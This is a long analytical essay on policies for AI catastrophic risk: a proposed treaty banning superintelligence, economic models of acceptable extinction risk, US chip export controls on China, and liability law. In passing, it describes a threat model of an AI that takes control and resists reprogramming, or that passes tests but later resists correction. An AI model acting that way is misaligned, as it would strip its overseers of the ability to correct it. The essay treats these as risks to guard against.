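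Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists Yudkowsky's probability of doom as above 95% in a list of expert estimates.

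In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The treaty's preamble takes the book's view, but the argument for the treaty requires a much lower probability of extinction. The team writes that many experts put the chance at around 10%, and that even this is unacceptable, since societies adopt strict safeguards against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. Taken literally, the comparison suggests an acceptable risk of a few hundredths of a percent. But nuclear safety rules still let people have electricity, while a ban gives up all the potential benefits of superintelligence, so the acceptable risk also depends on how much those benefits are worth.

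### What would count as proof of safety

The statement leaves "broad scientific consensus" undefined. If it means that nine in ten researchers put the risk below 1%, the field is far from reaching it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Under this definition, a fifth of researchers could also keep the ban in force forever by refusing to be convinced.

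The requirement for public support doesn't imply any particular level of risk, because a signatory could insist on it even if the danger were zero. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz reports that the organisers' own poll found that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. If that is right, the public would currently keep the ban.

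Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to present techniques and understanding, which leaves open the possibility that someone will eventually build superintelligence safely. But showing in advance that a particular system is safe would be very hard. As Growiec and Prettner summarise the argument, alignment has to succeed on the first critical try, because a superintelligence that had taken control would not let people reprogram it. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but here they would have to rely on theory and experiments with weaker systems.

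The draft treaty has the most detailed standard for lifting the restrictions. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and agree that their methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough, and they want governments to prepare for one that lasts decades.

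The treaty's own restrictions make this standard harder to meet. It would stop research that leads toward superintelligence, so alignment researchers would build their track record mostly on systems well below the frontier. Bostrom's objection to an early pause applies here too, since success with weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. The treaty does let its technical body authorise larger training runs for safety work, and whether the ban ever ended could depend on how freely that body used this power.

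### The cap on training and its enforcement

The draft treaty would forbid training any new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the amount that triggers duties under EU law. It would cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the main cap by mid-2025, and people could keep using them. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous.

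Inspectors would enforce the caps by monitoring chips. Countries would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. A cluster of 16 could stay outside. At full speed it would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24, so a single cluster of this size could not easily break the main cap.

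This protection weakens if algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, an ability that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take 10^22 in a little over four years. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as training, and its director-general could lower the caps for thirty days in an emergency without waiting for governments to agree.

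Research is much harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview. But they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on a new kind of AI that needs far less computing power.

Inspectors could also demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But each of these inspections would need the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own laboratories. The treaty would then depend on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, and it promises asylum to the whistleblowers.

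A country with credible evidence of a violation could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, an attack on the facility. The council would review an attack only afterwards. The threat may deter cheating, but it also creates a side harm (S). If enforcement added one percentage point to the chance of a war that killed a tenth of humanity, the expected deaths would equal those from a 0.1-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction.

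### The risk that economic models accept

None of the three proposals states an acceptable risk, but economists have tried to calculate one. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article the next year, compared a world without advanced AI to a gamble. With probability δ the AI immediately kills everyone, and otherwise it makes people much richer. A planner who maximises expected welfare should take the gamble if δ is below

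δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if all goes well)

Growiec and Prettner used the same comparison. In both models, the cutoff depends heavily on risk aversion (γ), which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however much consumption grows. Both papers treat values above 1 as more realistic.

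| Risk aversion (γ) | Jones: 10% annual growth | Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate | Jones: immediate infinite wealth | Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | – |

Jones's results for a γ of 2 show how the ceiling works. He assumes that a year of life is worth $250,000 to an average American, or about six times annual consumption. On a scale where death is zero, this puts present well-being at 6 and the ceiling at 7. Infinite wealth would therefore make life only a sixth better. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would also bring people closer to the ceiling without the risk, so Jones's planner would accept no more than a 7.1% chance of extinction in return for infinite wealth.

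The value of a longer life has no such ceiling, because an additional year is worth about as much as any other. Jones models a fall in the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Because he discounts the future, this raises the value of a life by a third instead of doubling it. That alone would justify a 25% risk, and faster growth raises this to 29%. Bostrom's go/no-go cut-off of 97% comes from a similar comparison with much longer lives and no discounting.

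Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the cutoff. With a γ of 2 and infinite wealth, a lower discount rate reduces the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate instead raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. Much of this rise comes from Jones's assumption of a fixed birth rate, which means that fewer deaths make the population grow faster permanently. In his simpler case, with no discounting and a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies an extinction risk of up to 50%.

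Someone who accepts the draft treaty's figure of 10% and has a γ of 2 should therefore reject the gamble if AI brings only wealth, but accept it if AI also doubles lifespans. Jones's model, like Bostrom's go/no-go model, leaves out the option of waiting, as Jones acknowledges. Someone with a cutoff of 29% could therefore still support a ban at a risk of 10% if they expect the risk to keep falling.

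### Why one cutoff is so much lower

Growiec and Prettner's main case has a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%. They assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year, which ought to make the gamble more attractive than Jones's 10%. Their cutoff is nevertheless only 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the results table and the discussion both give 0.28%.)

The difference comes mainly from the value they place on being alive. In their model, a person with just enough to survive is no better off than a dead one, and well-being rises with consumption above that minimum. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, subsistence would then cost $1 a year, which is far too low. The ratio also puts people today very close to the model's ceiling on well-being, so AI could add almost nothing.

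With a γ of 1.5, these inputs make a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Recalculating Growiec and Prettner's main case from their published formulas, with Jones's value of six and everything else the same, gives a cutoff of about 16%. Their very low figure is therefore weak support for a ban, although a person who did value life that highly would be consistent in demanding near-certainty.

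Their paper makes a stronger point about timing. A system might be aligned when it takes control but later resist correction as circumstances change, and tests before launch might not reveal this. In their main case, with a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would accept a 1.2% chance of extinction from this cause after 50 years. This is higher than 0.28% because people would have 50 prosperous years first, but the figure has the same problem with the value of life. If the danger instead grows with the economy, the planner never accepts the gamble. A ban's standard of proof therefore has to specify how long a system must remain safe.

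### The lowest useful chance of success

A ban can also increase the risk. If careful developers obey it and others don't, the first superintelligence may come from people who take fewer precautions. Whether this makes the ban harmful depends on three more probabilities:

- **v**, the chance that the ban holds until its supporters are ready to lift it
- **d**, the risk of catastrophe if the ban fails and less careful developers build superintelligence
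- **e**, the risk that remains when the ban ends as planned

With the ban, the total risk is v × e + (1 − v) × d. This is lower than the baseline risk p if v is above

v* = (d − p) / (d − e)

The break-even formula gives the same answer. The risk reduction comes from bans that hold, so r = v × (p − e) / p. The side harm comes from bans that fail, so S = (1 − v) × (d − p) × L. If the ban does no other harm, its benefit and harm are equal when v = v*.

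Suppose that the baseline risk is 20%, that less careful developers would double it to 40%, and that the ban would end once the risk was down to 2%. Then v* is 20 / 38, or about 53%. If the ban has only a 40% chance of holding, it raises the total risk from 20% to about 25%. Other illustrative beliefs give very different answers:

| Baseline risk (p) | Risk if the ban fails (d) | Risk when it ends (e) | Lowest useful chance of success (v*) |
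|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.5% | 84% |
| 20% | 40% | 2% | 53% |
| 95% | 99% | 2% | 4% |

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares can support a ban that will almost certainly fail, because failure would make things hardly any worse. An optimist about today's companies would need a ban to be very reliable before supporting it. Two people who agree that a ban has a 50% chance of holding could therefore disagree about whether to try it only because they differ over p.

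Delay raises the required v. By the rough calculation used for pauses, a twenty-year ban would lead to as many deaths as a 15-point rise in the risk of extinction, if superintelligence would otherwise have prevented every death. In the 20% example, the net benefit of a successful ban would then fall from 18 points to 3. Assuming that a failed ban causes no delay, v has to be at least 87%, or at least 55% if superintelligence would prevent only one death in ten.

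An open-ended ban also has to keep working year after year. For a ban to have a 53% chance of lasting twenty years, its chance of failing in any one year can be at most about 3.2%. For the same chance of lasting fifty years, the limit is about 1.3%.

The chance of failure also affects when to lift the ban. Suppose officials come to think a secret project has a 50% chance of succeeding, with a 40% risk of catastrophe if it does. Keeping the ban then carries a risk of at least 20%, so a careful public project with a 10% risk would be safer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day face this choice. People who now call a 10% risk unacceptable could therefore accept it later without changing their values.

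### Whether a ban would hold

Supporters rarely put a number on v. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but say its success is hard to predict. They think that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a halt by both countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years. On their account, v is close to zero unless nearly every country with advanced chips takes part or loses access to the chips.

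The main reason for optimism is that the chip supply chain is concentrated. In an online reply to the objection that other countries would carry on, MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential machines. If the countries that control these steps joined, outsiders would struggle to replace their chips as they wore out. Members would also get access to shared computing power, and countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions.

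MIRI accepts much of the critics' argument about partial adoption. If only some countries join, the cautious ones slow down while the reckless ones continue, and researchers may move to wherever their work is legal. A country that thinks it is close to superintelligence may rush to build it, and others may abandon the treaty to compete. Amodei objects to stopping development because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which is also a claim that v is low or d is high.

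Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent, and each side can cite them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, as did North Korea after withdrawing. Scher and colleagues note that even one such failure would defeat a ban on superintelligence. To prevent withdrawals like North Korea's, their draft would require a departing country to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, though a government determined to leave might refuse.

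Critics also doubt that governments would sign. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis, and proposes smaller steps in the meantime, such as registering chips and giving notice of large training runs. These steps matter even to someone who thinks a ban would fail today. Unrestricted research reduces the hardware a secret project needs, so v is likely to fall the longer governments wait, unless they get better at finding chips and checking how people use them.

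## Export controls on AI chips

The success of a worldwide ban on superintelligence would depend largely on who can get advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has repeatedly changed which chips the rules cover. Supporters and opponents of these controls both want the United States to stay ahead in AI. They disagree most about whether the capabilities that matter will arrive before China can make enough good chips of its own.

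### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The 2022 rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so Nvidia designed slower ones that met the limits. The Biden administration tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

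Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed several times. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the administration halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China. After a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. In January 2026 the government began reviewing applications to sell the H200 individually. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the government approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, and put a 25% tariff on the chips, which passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

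China's government then blocked most of the sales that the US had allowed. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

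Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also get round the controls by renting chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued a rule to stop this, which took effect on 19 November. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H200s. At full speed, these would take about five months to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than four years to perform 10^26. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough for everyday use, but not enough in one place to train a frontier model quickly.

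The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. (The department had used its export powers against models as well as chips in June, when it made Anthropic withdraw two of its own.)

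### The break-even chance of early arrival

The timing argument needs three quantities:

- **t**, the chance that decisive AI capabilities arrive while the controls still bind
- **G**, the gain from the controls if they do
- **H**, the harm from speeding China's self-sufficiency in chips if they do not

Capabilities are decisive if they give whoever has them first a large military or economic advantage. The controls bind for as long as China has much less computing power than it would without them.

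If Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they buy Chinese ones, and the makers can spend the revenue on improving them. If decisive capabilities arrive soon, these improvements come too late to matter, and the controls have kept computing power from a rival at the critical moment. If the capabilities arrive much later, China may have a large chip industry that no American rule can reach, while American companies have lost a market and some influence. The controls are worthwhile if

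t × G > (1 − t) × H

which gives a break-even chance of

t* = H / (G + H)

This threshold has the same form as the doctors' treatment threshold, with the probability of early arrival in place of the probability of disease. If G is three times H, t* is 25%, so consistent supporters have a t of at least 25% and consistent opponents have a t of at most 25%.

| Gain compared with harm (G / H) | Break-even chance (t*) |
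|---|---|
| Half as large | 67% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times | 25% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 1% |

Whether to support the controls depends on timing only for people who think G and H are similar in size. Someone who thinks G is a hundred times H should support the controls even if they put t at 2% and so expect the capabilities to arrive too late.

G combines several beliefs. If a rival with decisive capabilities would have a 10% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, and the controls would remove 30% of that risk, G is $300 billion. If H is $100 billion, t* is then 25%, and the baseline risk (p) at that threshold is 2.5% (25% of 10%). If smuggling halves the effect of the controls, t* rises to 40%. If there is no smuggling but the rival's chance of causing the disaster is only 1%, t* rises to 77%.

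The controls also cost American companies sales, no matter when the capabilities arrive. Adding this cost (C) changes the formula to (H + C) / (G + H), so a C of $20 billion would raise the 25% to 30%. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. But C is much smaller than that if Nvidia can sell the same production elsewhere, as its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, suggested when she pointed to unfilled orders for newer chips. Sending a chip to an American laboratory instead of a Chinese one also adds to G, because it widens the lead both by increasing American computing power and by limiting China's.

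### What each side says about timing

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the industry's best-known supporter of the controls. In January 2026 he called H200 sales "a big mistake" and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports. That month he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but "could also be considerably further out". By June he was more definite, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the established relationship between computing power and capability lasts "only a year or two longer".

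If someone gives powerful AI a 60% chance of arriving within two years and expects the controls to bind for that long, their t is at least 60%, and they should support the controls unless H is more than one and a half times G. Amodei thinks G is enormous. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Such a large G would justify controls even at a low t, so we can't infer short timelines from his support alone. The comparison assumes a three-year lead, but he puts the usual American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months.

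Think-tank supporters make a similar argument about timing, but with a different milestone. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) warns that China is copying the abilities of American models "just as a critical threshold approaches", by which it means the point at which AI speeds up AI research. A small lead at that point could grow, because the leader's better models would help it build the next ones sooner. If so, G is largest for the chips that China would receive shortly before the threshold.

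Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for selling AI chips to China in an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel's case for controls depended on timing. He said that China might eventually make more chips than anyone, but that there were "these few critical years" in which American companies could reach dangerous capabilities first and prepare for them. Huang asked which year was critical, and Patel said it was the next few years. Huang replied that the world's AI models then had to be built on American technology during those years. When Patel asked how this would prevent cyberattacks by a rival with better models, Huang said, "There's no guarantee either way."

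Huang's main answer was that G is close to zero. He said that China had "already reached that threshold and beyond", meaning that it had enough computing power for the attacks Patel feared. If that is right, t* is close to 100%, and Huang could oppose the controls even while expecting decisive capabilities next year. His other argument concerns H and looks further ahead. He predicted that "in a few years time" the United States would want to export its AI technology to India, Africa and the Middle East, and would find that the best free models run best on Chinese chips. He had told an audience in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Fortune (2025).

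Patel saw a tension in these arguments, since if Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better, the chips must let them train better models. Huang answered that a buyer without a better choice takes what is available, and later conceded the point about computing power: "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He is therefore claiming that the benefit to American technology outweighs what China gains, so he needs an estimate of G and cannot assume that it is zero. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, calls Huang an "unreliable narrator" who argues for his own business. Amodei also has a commercial interest, because Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that would buy the chips.

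The officials who have favoured sales say much less about when capabilities will arrive. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 exports faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that in November Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one suspected smuggler to avoid a diplomatic "blow up", and explained, "We're having a very good relationship with China right now." Good relations may be worth having, and damage to them counts against controls, but this concern implies no estimate of t.

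The government's position as a whole fits a middling t. It allowed H200 sales but continued to ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Suppose the potential gain from banning H200s equals the potential harm, so that the ban breaks even at 50%. Suppose also that the potential gain from banning Blackwells is nine times the potential harm, so that the ban breaks even at 10%. A consistent official who allows sales of H200s but not Blackwells would then have a t between 10% and 50%.

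### When short timelines favour sales, and long ones controls

How soon decisive capabilities arrive matters only relative to how long the controls bind. For t, the chance that the capabilities arrive while the controls bind, to reach 25%, the yearly chance of arrival must be 25% if the controls bind for one year, about 9% if they bind for three, and just under 3% if they bind for ten. Someone who expects the capabilities to take a long time can therefore still support controls that are hard enough to evade that they bind for many years.

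Controls on chipmaking machines may be an example. Patel points out that China can't buy the most advanced ones, and expects it to be stuck with an older generation of manufacturing for several years while Nvidia moves through newer ones. Huang thinks China will advance. A chip sold today will be out of date in about five years, but a chipmaking machine can help produce new chips throughout that time. Someone who expects decisive AI in fifteen years might, without contradiction, sell the chips but refuse to sell the machines.

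Very short timelines can weaken the case for a new restriction. If decisive capabilities will arrive in six months, stopping chip sales today would hardly affect what China can build by then, because chips take weeks to deliver and install, and training a large model takes months more. It would still limit how many copies of a model China could run, which Patel thinks matters a great deal because a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. But most of the chips China would use to run those copies are already in place.

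The case for sales under long timelines also assumes that sales slow China's chip industry, but what happened with the H200 suggests they might not. AsiaOne reports that Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed the computing power. If China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, H is small, and t* is low even for someone who expects to wait decades. Patel similarly notes that Chinese companies learned to make their own cars and phones even though Tesla and Apple sold excellent ones there.

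Beijing's decision weakens the supporters' case too. A ban on chips that China refuses to buy denies it nothing, so G is also small while the refusal lasts. In that case, the H200 decisions of 2025 and 2026 mattered less than either side thought. Chips that Chinese companies use outside the mainland matter more, because Beijing's import limits don't apply to them.

Some people fear losing control of AI more than they fear China. For them, the controls are valuable if the leading companies use the extra time to make their systems safer, as Amodei wants. If they go as fast as they can, the controls mainly change who builds a dangerous system first. Someone with this view could expect advanced AI very soon and still see little benefit in the controls.

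### Chips, algorithms and the uses of a lead

The size of G depends first on how strongly a model's abilities depend on computing power. Amodei bases his forecast on more than a decade of evidence that capability rises with computing power, and he credits export controls with much of the American lead. Huang replies that most advances have come from better algorithms, and that half the world's AI researchers are in China. He says hardware alone improves by about 25% a year, while good computer science can make an algorithm ten times as efficient. He adds that Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software flaws, needed only a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power.

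Chips remain important as algorithms improve. An algorithm that does ten times as much with each chip makes each exported chip ten times as useful. Researchers also need chips to test ideas for better algorithms. Patel says that leaders of Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, who are well placed to know, name computing power as their main constraint. Huang's point is strongest for abilities that have already been demonstrated, because a follower can reach these with much less computing power than the leader used.

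Estimates of China's own supply differ widely. Patel cites outside estimates that China can produce a tenth as much computing power as the United States has. He says that the Huawei 910C, the best-known Chinese AI chip, has a third to a half of the H200's performance. Huang says that Huawei ships "millions" of chips, that Chinese companies can link twice as many together, and that abundant electricity makes up for their inefficiency. But when he argues that America is safely ahead, he says that the country has a hundred times as much computing power as anywhere else. If true, this would put China further behind than the estimates Patel cites. The two figures probably measure different things, and neither is precise enough to determine r.

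Licensed imports have added little so far. According to AsiaOne, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong. At an assumed $30,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales would cover only 80,000 chips, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each approved company could buy up to 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. James also thinks the H200 came too late, because Chinese chips had by then taken over the market.

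Rented and smuggled chips may have mattered much more. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens told the publication that some of this training may have happened in foreign data centres. Critics attribute as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China. For the latest quarter, that would be about $23 billion, nearly ten times the licensed sales. If the true figure is even half that, the controls on direct sales covered only a small part of China's supply, and the remote-access rule could raise r more than any decision about the H200.

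The main smuggling case shows how slow enforcement can be. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to the government, the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. Any chips that reached China in the meantime would still be useful today.

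Chinese developers can also make up for missing chips by distilling American models (training their own on the outputs). CNAS notes that an April 2026 White House memorandum described foreign distillation efforts, mainly from China, as deliberate and industrial in scale. Chip controls don't stop distillation, although developers still need chips to train and run the copy.

There is no comparable evidence about how China would use a lead. Amodei fears military dominance and repression that citizens could never overthrow. Huang calls China an adversary but thinks treating it as an enemy makes the world more dangerous, and he wants American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use AI for. Neither gives a probability. In the earlier example, reducing the chance that a rival would cause the disaster from 10% to 5% raises t* from 25% to 40%, the same increase as halving the effect of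 the controls.

### How long denial can last

A laboratory that copies a capability usually pays much less than the one that developed it. Sytsma's RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) models how this affects governments trying to keep dangerous capabilities from people they don't trust. In the model, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. Better hardware, better algorithms and the spread of knowledge reduce the cost, so more and more actors find the capability worth acquiring. The government has to watch all of them, and the burden may eventually exceed what it can sustain, weakening controls even if the policy stays the same.

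The basic effect is easy to put into numbers. If controls multiply the cost of a capability by M, and the cost falls by a share f each year, a buyer who could have afforded it today has to wait

log(M) / −log(1 − f) years

The waits below illustrate this formula and do not come from Sytsma's model. The faster rate is the one the draft treaty cites for the computation needed to reach a given ability.

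| Controls multiply the cost by | Cost falls by half a year | Cost falls by two-thirds a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 8 months |
| 5 | 2.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years |

Tougher controls have diminishing returns. Making a capability ten times as expensive delays it by about two years at the faster rate, and making it a hundred times as expensive only doubles the delay.

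The actual American lead of 6 to 12 months gives a rough check. If China had a tenth of the computing power and no other way to catch up, it should be about two years behind at the faster rate. The actual lead corresponds to the United States having only 1.7 to 3 times as much computing power. Rented chips, smuggling, distillation and China's ability to concentrate its chips on a few projects could explain the difference. The estimate of a tenth may also be too low.

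How long the controls bind is different from how long they delay any one capability. If China stayed a year behind for a decade, the controls would bind for ten years and t could be high, but each new capability would still reach China a year after it reached the United States. The length of that delay affects G, because one year of warning is worth less than five.

Sytsma also finds that higher costs mainly influence actors who are unsure whether a capability is worth its price. A criminal group may give up if the price rises from $10 million to $100 million. China's government would probably pay ten times the normal price for a decisive capability, so controls on China have to limit how many chips it can get at any price. As costs fall, more of the danger comes from smaller actors, and a rule covering sales to large Chinese data centres does little about them.

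In Sytsma's model, a denial policy fails only if three conditions hold at once, and governments can influence two of them. Enforcement methods whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows make failure less likely. Even so, controls provide only "a limited window of time", and he recommends using it to prepare defences and to restrict the other things an attacker needs. An AI model that can design a virus is less dangerous if nobody can buy the necessary laboratory materials without screening, and those materials may remain scarce long after such models are common.

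Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows how even a short lead can be useful. The company withheld it from the public while software makers repaired the flaws the model had found. If a Chinese laboratory had built an equivalent a month later, a two-month repair programme would have been only half finished. The same lead would have been almost useless if nobody had started the repairs. A supporter of controls therefore has to believe both that t is above t* and that someone will use the time well.

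### The government's share of chip revenue

Economists often recommend taxing a product that endangers other people. If the tax equals the expected harm, a sale will go ahead only when it is worth more to the buyer and seller than that harm. If the 15% fee on H20 sales and the 25% tariff on H200s were set this way, they would reflect the government's estimate of the expected harm.

The tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would come to at most $600 million. That equals the expected loss from a rise of 0.006 percentage points, or about 1 in 17,000, in the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. A government that allowed the sales only for the money would have to think they added less risk than that. The Trump administration also saw other benefits, including better relations with China, so it could accept a higher risk. Its refusal to allow sales of Blackwell chips at any fee suggests that it doesn't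 think a buyer can simply pay for the risk.

The rates also did not follow the risk. If an H20 sells for $12,000 and an H200 for $30,000, the 15% fee on the H20 is $1,800 and the 25% fee on the H200 is $7,500. The H200 has almost seven times the processing power, so the fee per unit of power fell by more than a third even though the rate rose. A price on the risk should also rise when decisive capabilities seem closer, because chips sold shortly before those capabilities arrive do the most harm. The rate stayed at 25% between January and November 2026, although Amodei and others became more confident that powerful AI was near.

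Law and politics explain the fees better. The 15% fee came from a bargain between the president and the companies. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the later charge was a tariff on chips entering the country on their way to China.

The fee is also hard to reconcile with the argument for selling. If sales make America safer by keeping Chinese developers on American technology, the government should want as many as possible and charge nothing, since a fee makes Huawei's chips more competitive. If sales make America less safe, the fee compensates only if the government spends it on reducing the danger. The $600 million would cover forty years of the federal AI testing centre's assumed budget of $15 million a year, but nothing in the arrangement reserves the money for that purpose.

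## Liability and compulsory insurance

A government that sets a tax equal to the expected harm has to estimate that harm in advance. Under liability law, whoever causes the harm pays for it afterwards, and the legislature doesn't need an estimate. Somebody still has to judge how likely the harm is. Depending on the rule, that may be a court, a developer or an insurer.

### Negligence and strict liability

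In American law, people who injure others by accident usually have to pay only if they were negligent, meaning that they failed to take reasonable care. The best-known test of reasonable care is the Hand rule, which arose from a case in which a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. If B is the burden of a precaution, such as keeping an attendant on board, P the probability of an accident without it and L the loss, the owner owed the precaution if

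B < P × L

This treats the precaution as certain to prevent the accident. If the precaution only makes the accident less likely, P is the reduction in probability (p × r), and the test becomes the break-even formula with no side harm.

A finding of negligence therefore implies a minimum probability. Suppose a developer skipped a $5 million test, and its model then caused a $10 billion disaster. A court that applies the formula and finds the developer negligent must think the test would have lowered the chance of disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points. If the court thinks the test would have halved the risk, it must put the risk without the test above 0.1%. The court has to judge the risk as it looked before the disaster, which is hard for people who know it happened.

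In practice, a court hearing a car accident case asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024). Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that its safeguards were likely to fail. A verdict in the developer's favour may therefore be no evidence of how dangerous the court thought the model was.

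Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. American law already applies this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, and Weil wants courts to apply it to frontier AI. The court then only has to decide whether the system caused the harm, not how likely the harm was. The developer estimates that probability when it chooses its precautions and decides whether to release the model. When a release would earn $1 billion but might cause a $10 billion disaster, the developer should go ahead if it puts the risk below 10%.

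Supporting strict liability implies very little about p, since the rule costs developers little if their models do no harm. An opponent who thinks the risk is tiny therefore needs another objection, and Ramakrishnan (2026) offers one in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that pays for every misuse of a feature but receives only part of its benefit may withhold it even if it is useful. Suppose a coding tool is worth $100 million to society, of which the developer keeps $10 million, and the expected damage from misuse is $30 million. Strict liability would lead the developer to withhold the tool, although society would gain a net $70 million from it.

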